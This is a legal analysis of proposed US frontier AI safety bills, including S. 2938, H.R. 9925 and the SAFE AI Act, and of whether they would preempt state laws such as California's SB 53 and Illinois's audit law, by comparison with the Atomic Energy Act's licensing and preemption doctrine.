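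Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have proposed a third approach, the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) described it as a "floor – not a ceiling" for state law. The sponsors released an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft in early December.

Their draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A company would not necessarily need a license, but it could fail the test, which is not possible under S. 2938.

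The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain meaningful human oversight of AI development. Hashim and colleagues thought the oversight power would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. Most of the draft's requirements would take effect after 18 months, but the power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately.

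Trahan has produced a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Unlike H.R. 9925, the revised bill would not preempt stronger state laws, and neither would the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act draft. Section 9 therefore reflects the bargain that Obernolte and Trahan reached in July, and Trahan has since moved away from it.

None of these proposals was close to becoming law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills during the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

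### Comparison with the Atomic Energy Act

The Atomic Energy Act, S. 2938 and H.R. 9925 all contain a default prohibition, but they set very different conditions for lifting it. A utility has to convince the NRC that its reactor will be safe. Under S. 2938 a developer has to cooperate with testing, and under H.R. 9925 a large developer has to file a statement and pay a fee. A company that met these requirements could release a dangerous model under either AI bill, unless the Commerce Secretary used the emergency power in H.R. 9925.

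A reactor stays off until the NRC decides it is safe, but under H.R. 9925 an emergency order expires unless the Commerce Secretary decides to renew it, and the developer can then use the model again. The bill therefore puts the burden on the government to keep finding an imminent danger.

Nuclear licensing also covers the fuel, whereas the AI bills focus on models and their developers, and neither bill would require a license for advanced chips or data centers. H.R. 9925 would include some of the Act's continuous control, because developers would keep reporting after release and very large ones would face repeated assessments.

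The agencies would also have less power than the NRC to expand their own authority. Under S. 2938, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the models the bill covers, but the definition would take effect only if Congress approved it. Under H.R. 9925, the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but could not lower them. If better training methods let companies build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to act before either agency could regulate those models.

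| Feature | Atomic Energy Act | S. 2938 | H.R. 9925 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Federal for all special nuclear material until 1964; private ownership under license since then | Private; officials would study options including nationalization | Private; large developers must disclose major owners |
| Default prohibition | No reactor without a license | No deployment unless the developer takes part in testing and provides materials | No development, deployment or operation by a large developer without a filing and fee |
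| Safety finding | Required before a reactor operates | None; testers report on risks, but a bad result does not block release | None before release; IVOs assess very large developers, and emergency orders require a finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| Inspection | NRC inspectors at operating power plants | Energy Department tests, with access to code, data and weights on request | Private auditors and IVOs; the Under Secretary can order extra assessments |
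| Sanctions | Civil penalties of up to $372,240 per violation per day, loss of license and prison for willful violations | Fines of at least $1 million a day | Usually up to $1 million per violation per day; $10,000 a day for not registering; up to $10 million a day or prison for violating an emergency order |
| State role | Some materials by agreement; economic regulation of power plants; no general power over reactor radiation safety | No provision | State attorneys general can enforce most federal duties; section 9 bars new state duties on developers in three areas |
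| Duration | Permanent statute; commercial reactor licenses last up to 40 years and are renewable | Seven years unless Congress renews the program | No expiry date; final emergency orders last up to 90 days and are renewable |

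## Whether a frontier AI agency would occupy a field

S. 2938 does not mention state law, and section 9 of H.R. 9925 displaces it on only three subjects. If either bill became law, a court could still find that Congress had reserved all of frontier AI safety to the federal government, as courts found with nuclear safety. That is unlikely, because both bills resemble the Atomic Energy Act mostly in ways that judges did not rely on.

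### The argument for an exclusive federal field

A developer trying to escape a state safety law could argue as follows:

1. Congress has put federal officials with technical expertise in charge of the subject.
2. Frontier models could help an enemy build weapons or attack infrastructure, so the federal interest is dominant.
3. Those officials can examine the models, including secrets that no state should hold.
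4. The federal government can stop a dangerous model.
5. Congress would not have built this system and then let fifty states add their own rules, so it must have meant federal control of AI safety to be exclusive.

A court would need evidence that Congress excluded the states, and the creation of an expert agency provides very little. Federal experts regulate cars, medicines and air pollution, and states have laws on all of them. Besides having expertise, the AEC could set binding safety standards for everything it licensed. Under S. 2938 the Energy Department could only recommend safety measures, and under H.R. 9925 developers would choose their own risk thresholds. Expertise is still a good reason to prefer federal regulation. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) argues that Illinois cannot competently run a complex audit program for out-of-state technology companies, and that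 the state's new audit law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules.

The national security premise is stronger and has a precedent outside nuclear law. In *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941), the Supreme Court struck down a Pennsylvania law that required foreigners to register with the state every year, because Congress had set up its own registration system and the subject affected foreign relations. The Court later described the registration of foreigners as an occupied field. So if the federal interest is strong enough, Congress can occupy a field without licensing anyone.

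A developer could add that S. 2938 lists national security first among AI risks, but the list also includes civil liberties and labor markets, which states have long regulated. The catastrophes in H.R. 9925 include murder and theft, which are mostly matters of state law. A defense interest also does not determine how far a federal field extends. The Atomic Energy Act refers repeatedly to "the common defense and security", yet Congress let states license some nuclear materials.

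Access to models would probably matter least, since the courts that found that federal law occupied the field hardly mentioned NRC inspections. The classified testing in S. 2938 could cause a narrower conflict with state law. A state could not make a developer publish a classified test report, but the rest of its disclosure law would be unaffected.

The power to stop a model most resembles nuclear licensing, but a nuclear license rests on a federal finding that the reactor is safe. A state that sets a stricter radiation limit is therefore disputing that finding. Under the AI bills, federal officials would make no safety decision about most models, so a state rule could not contradict one.

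The developer's conclusion also needs evidence that federal control is exclusive. In the nuclear cases, much of that evidence came from section 274's procedure for transferring power to the states. Neither AI bill has such a procedure or a list of powers that a federal agency must keep.

### The argument against

When Congress opened the nuclear industry to private companies in 1954, states had no reactor safety programs for federal law to displace. By contrast, California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier AI models. Bullock notes that Obernolte and Trahan's June draft copied parts of California's law, SB 53, almost word for word.

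That helps the states, because it strengthens the usual presumption that federal law does not displace their health and safety powers. A developer would reply that laws passed in 2025 and 2026 are too recent to be a tradition, and that AI is as new as nuclear fission was. The Supreme Court did weigh the novelty of nuclear technology in 1983, but the federal government had monopolized that technology. Private companies built frontier AI in states that already had laws on negligence, fraud and dangerous products.

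S. 2938 would be an especially odd basis for an exclusive federal field. A Congress that is still collecting evidence about how to regulate AI has probably not decided to bar states from regulating it. If the bill occupied the field, state safety laws would become unenforceable when it passed and might become enforceable again when the testing program expired seven years later. Congress could choose that result, but it would be strange to do so without saying so in the bill.

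H.R. 9925 more clearly leaves part of the field to the states. It defines three subjects on which state laws must give way, and it would not need to do so if it closed the whole field of AI safety. The bill also lets developers redact published reports to comply with "Federal or State law", which implies that they would still have duties under state law.

State attorneys general would enforce the federal rules in H.R. 9925. This is weaker evidence against field preemption than it seems, because Congress could want their help and still insist on a single set of national rules.

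### Why section 9 does not settle the question

Section 9's list of what is preempted does not settle whether other state laws are preempted too. In *Freightliner Corp. v. Myrick* (1995), the Supreme Court held that an express preemption clause does not rule out implied preemption, though it accepted that such a clause can suggest that Congress meant to preempt nothing else.

In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), the federal car safety statute had both an express preemption clause and a savings clause for common-law liability. The Supreme Court still barred a lawsuit over a car without an airbag, because federal officials had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several ways of protecting passengers.

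The savings clause in H.R. 9925 also protects less than it appears to, because it begins with "Nothing in this section", as subsection (k) of section 274 does. It stops section 9 from displacing certain state laws, but it would not stop a court from finding that the bill's provisions on audits or emergency orders displaced those laws by implication.

Even so, section 9 is strong evidence against an occupied field. If a court found one, nearly three pages of careful definitions would be pointless. *Geier* involved a conflict with a particular federal policy. Such a conflict is the more realistic danger for state AI laws, and it is harder to predict because it depends partly on what federal officials do after the bill passes.

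### Five state laws under three statutes

If Congress copied the Atomic Energy Act for AI, nobody could train or release a frontier model without a license from a federal agency, which would first have to find the model safe. States could take over the regulation of less dangerous models by agreement with the agency, but not of frontier models. They could still regulate AI for purposes other than safety. Like the Atomic Energy Act, the law would have no general preemption clause.

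These are the likely results under that imaginary statute and the two bills:

| State law | Copy of the Atomic Energy Act | S. 2938 | H.R. 9925 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish safety frameworks and report incidents | Probably invalid | Valid, except for classified material | Probably invalid under section 9 |
| Mandatory outside audits | Invalid | Valid, except for classified material | Probably invalid under section 9 |
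| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Invalid | Probably valid | Probably valid if developers need no state approval, but uncertain |
| Damages for catastrophic harm | Probably valid, at least for compensation | Valid | Valid under general law; less certain under a law aimed at AI |
| Data center moratorium based on electricity costs | Valid | Valid | Valid |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. If a federal AI law copied the Atomic Energy Act, the state would be regulating federally licensed work for a safety purpose, which courts do not allow in the nuclear field. California could argue that publishing a document does not change how a company builds a model. That argument might save a simple disclosure rule, but SB 53 aims to improve how companies manage catastrophic risks.

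S. 2938 would leave California's SB 53 in place, because a developer could cooperate with federal testers and still publish the framework SB 53 requires. Section 9 of H.R. 9925 names both disclosure and incident reporting, so that bill would probably preempt the California law.

Section 9 bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", but the bill does not define "new", so its effect on SB 53 is uncertain. If "new" means created after the federal law passes, California could still enforce all of SB 53. If it means going beyond the federal obligations, California could enforce only the parts that duplicate federal law. The ban on enforcing state laws, as well as adopting them, and the sponsors' promise of a single national standard both suggest that the sponsors meant to cover existing laws.

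**Audits.** Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026 and will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A copy of the Atomic Energy Act for AI would displace the audit requirement, because Illinois would be adding its own safety inspection to a federal license. Under S. 2938, a developer might have to admit both federal testers and private auditors, but that duplication alone would not make the two laws conflict.

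H.R. 9925 would expressly displace the Illinois audits. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would displace state laws immediately, while the market for federally licensed assessors would take years to develop. This is a fair criticism of the IVO system, but it applies less to the bill's simpler compliance audits, which would begin within a year. If a new Congress passed the same bill in early 2027, those audits would start at about the same time as the Illinois audits.

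**Damages.** If criminals used a frontier model to attack a city's water system, the families of people who died might sue the developer for negligence. *Silkwood* suggests that they could recover compensation even under an AI statute copied from the Atomic Energy Act. But the Supreme Court relied heavily on the Price-Anderson Act in that case, and an AI statute without a similar history would give developers more room to argue that federal law preempts such claims.

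H.R. 9925 gives immunity to IVOs but not to developers, so a court would probably infer that Congress left developers liable. Section 9 also preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, which should include ordinary negligence law.

However, LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* found very little agreement among experts about what "generally applicable" means. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* criticized similar language in a White House proposal and described how companies could exploit it. In lawsuits over suicide and violence, chatbot developers have argued that their chatbots are not products and that developers owe no duty of care to people who use them for therapy. If a state amends its liability law to rule out these arguments, the law targets AI and loses the protection of the savings clause.

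Even without that protection, H.R. 9925 would displace the law only if it were on one of the three subjects in section 9. A claim that a developer failed to publish a warning about a catastrophic risk would be the most vulnerable to preemption. The Supreme Court has held in other cases that a "requirement" in a preemption clause can include a duty that courts enforce through damages.

A state that halted new data centers because they raised electricity bills would be in much the same position as California in 1983. It should win even under an AI law copied from the Atomic Energy Act, as long as its economic concern was believable. The two real bills do not regulate data center construction at all, so under them the better comparison is with uranium mining in Virginia, and the state could probably win even if it admitted that it was also afraid of AI.

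### Banning the release of a dangerous model

The release ban is the hardest case of the five under H.R. 9925. Such a state law would prohibit releasing a frontier model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and would let the state's attorney general sue for penalties. Section 9 covers disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting, but not release.

A developer would rely on the definition of outside assessment. In the U.S. House bill, this includes checks on whether a developer has complied with any requirement about releasing a model, if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk. It also includes any requirement to obtain certification, registration or "other approval" as a condition of release. A state would therefore lose if it made developers wait for its permission or hand over their model weights for a safety assessment.

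A plain ban doesn't require anyone to assess the model before the developer releases it. The attorney general would sue after the release, as with any other unlawful act. The definition covers checking requirements, and seems to assume that some may exist.

The developer would answer that the ban works like an approval system, since no careful company would release a powerful model without asking the state first. Courts sometimes consider how a law works as well as how it is written, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the slaughterhouse case that Roberts cited in *Virginia Uranium*. But in that case Congress had expressly barred states from adding rules on slaughterhouse operations. Under H.R. 9925, the developer would first have to show that Congress had barred states from making rules about release.

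The developer could also argue from the savings clause, which preserves state regulation of businesses that use AI, provided that the state imposes no substantive obligations on developers about "model development, training, evaluation, or release". That condition suggests that the sponsors did not expect states to impose such obligations. But limiting what a savings clause protects does not by itself prohibit anything. Subsection (k) of section 274 had the same problem, but the rest of that section filled the gap, and section 9 has nothing comparable.

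It also matters what Congress would put in place of the state law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that Congress has typically replaced the state laws it preempts with a substantive federal rule. H.R. 9925 does this for disclosure, audits and incident reports, but it has no general federal standard for release that could replace a state ban.

The state has the better reading of section 9's text, but it could not rely on the usual presumption against preemption to settle any doubt. Since 2016 the Supreme Court has declined to apply that presumption when it interprets an express preemption clause.

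The remaining argument is implied conflict. A developer can obey both governments by keeping the model off the market, so it would have to argue that the ban obstructs what Congress wanted. ARI complains that H.R. 9925 leaves companies to decide whether a model's benefits justify its risks. A developer could use the same point in its defense, comparing itself to the car companies in *Geier*, which federal officials had deliberately left free to choose. Its case would be stronger if a licensed IVO had found its safety measures acceptable.

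But H.R. 9925 does not treat an IVO's approval as permission to release a model. Federal officials in *Geier* had reasons to want a variety of safety devices on the road, but it is hard to see why Congress would want a variety of dangerous models. The sponsors also applied section 8's ban on other emergency restrictions only to federal officials, though they could have included the states.

A plain ban would therefore probably survive H.R. 9925. It would have an even better chance under S. 2938, because the Energy Department would not certify models as fit for release.

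### The dispute over the June draft

The temporary preemption clause in the Great American AI Act draft covered state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", and readers disagreed sharply about what that phrase meant.

Bullock thought this went much too far. Bullock expected courts to look at a law's effect on development, so states could not keep a law in force by calling it a rule about deployment. On that reading, the draft would almost certainly have displaced parts of a Texas law on AI systems designed to produce child sexual abuse material, along with Colorado's law on automated decisions and California's law on disclosing training data. It might also have displaced child safety laws for chatbots, if companies could realistically comply only by changing how they trained their models.

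*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply on the Substack Out of Control, argued that Bullock had overlooked the word "model". Only a few companies train frontier models, while a huge number of businesses build products on them. The draft defined development as work on a model before its deployment, and expressly preserved state laws on products and services that use the model. The reply therefore concluded that the preemption clause was extremely narrow.

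The reply is more convincing on several examples. Idaho's chatbot law requires measures such as disclosures and protections for minors, which a company can provide with filters and account settings without retraining a model. It also exempts model developers from liability for violations by other companies that run chatbots. The Texas law does not allow civil penalties for undeployed systems.

But "extremely narrow" is an overstatement. Both sides accepted that the clause probably covered at least part of California's law on training data, and Trahan's office said the clause would preempt that law, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That law is not about catastrophic risk, so the draft would have removed more than the state frontier safety laws it was replacing. The reply also barely addressed Bullock's main concern, that the draft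 would block stronger safety laws that states might otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029.

A release ban would have been one of those laws. The draft's definition of development included deciding whether a model meets the safety thresholds for deployment, which is the decision a release ban regulates. A state could have argued that release happens "upon" deployment, a stage at which the draft preserved state law, but it would have had a harder case than under section 9.

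Bullock had said that replacing state rules on transparency, audits and incidents with federal rules on the same subjects would be a reasonable compromise. Section 9 comes much closer to that. It covers disclosures about training only if they relate to catastrophic risk, so California's training data law should survive.

ARI still warns that loose drafting could affect laws that protect patients and consumers. The provision on incident reports supports this concern, because it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without requiring that they be catastrophic. If a state ordered developers to report injuries caused by a medical chatbot, it might be unable to enforce the order.

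### Nuclear secrets in AI models

The Atomic Energy Act may already displace some state AI rules, even without a federal AI statute. The Act controls "Restricted Data", which includes nuclear weapon design information. This information is classified from the moment it exists, even if someone works it out independently. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson argue that the rule could apply to an AI model that produces bomb designs, and perhaps to the weights of an openly released model if people could extract the designs from them.

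The main example is a 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Although the writer had used interviews and public sources, a federal judge temporarily blocked publication after the government argued that the article combined ideas in a way nobody had published before. A language model could similarly combine ideas from scattered scientific papers.

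Zhang and Henderson also suggest that the federal government may have exclusive authority over the risks of nuclear information, because the Act "does not contain a savings clause". The quoted statement is wrong about the Act as a whole, because sections 271 and 274(k) are both savings clauses.

Neither clause is about information, so the paper may be referring only to the provisions on secrecy. But those provisions have savings clauses too. Section 146 of the Atomic Energy Act provides that the main rules on Restricted Data "shall not exclude the applicable provisions of any other laws". Section 231 has almost the same wording for the related crimes.

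It is less clear that "other laws" includes state laws. Congress named the states in sections 271 and 274 but not in section 146. Section 146 also bars any "Government agency" from using other laws inconsistently with the secrecy rules, and the Act defines "Government agency" to mean federal bodies. The drafters were probably thinking of federal laws such as the espionage statutes. A state could still argue that "any other laws" is broad enough to include its own.

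Even if the Act had no savings clause, that would not prove that Congress wanted exclusive control. A better argument for Zhang and Henderson's conclusion is that protecting military secrets is a federal job, and states have no real tradition of doing it. A state that made its own list of forbidden bomb designs would probably lose in court. The *Progressive* case offers little support here because it was a dispute between the federal government and a magazine and involved no state law.

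The field would also be small. Zhang and Henderson discuss California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It would have made developers liable for mass casualties involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The rules on Restricted Data don't cover nerve gas or engineered viruses. Even for nuclear weapons, compensating the victims of an attack is different from deciding which information is secret.

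A transparency law could conflict more directly with federal law if it required a developer to publish test results that contained a workable bomb design. SB 53 avoids this by letting developers redact material to protect national security or comply with federal law.

### Provisions that would change the answer

Congress could create an exclusive federal field for AI safety with a single sentence like the one in the grain warehouse statute. Neither AI bill has one. Without it, several other changes would make field preemption more likely:

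- **A general safety license.** If developers needed a federal finding that a model was safe before releasing it, states could probably not require their own licenses. Stricter state limits on what licensed models may do would be less certain to fall, as they would have been for reactors without section 274.
- **Agreements with states.** If Congress let states take over some AI regulation on federal conditions but reserved frontier models to a federal agency, courts could repeat the reasoning they used about reactors.
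- **A fourth subject in section 9.** Adding the release of models to the list would invalidate the state release ban without creating a wider field.

The first of these could result from the licensing recommendations that S. 2938 requires. The recommendations would not displace any state law, but a later statute based on them might.

Congress could also state more clearly that it intends to preserve state laws. A clause beginning "Nothing in this Act" would protect state laws more broadly than one beginning "Nothing in this section", especially if it expressly allowed stricter state safety rules. After *Geier*, Congress would be sensible to add that federal inaction does not prevent a state from acting.

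Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act provides for federal approval of new models and allows stronger state laws, which shows that licensing and state regulation can coexist.
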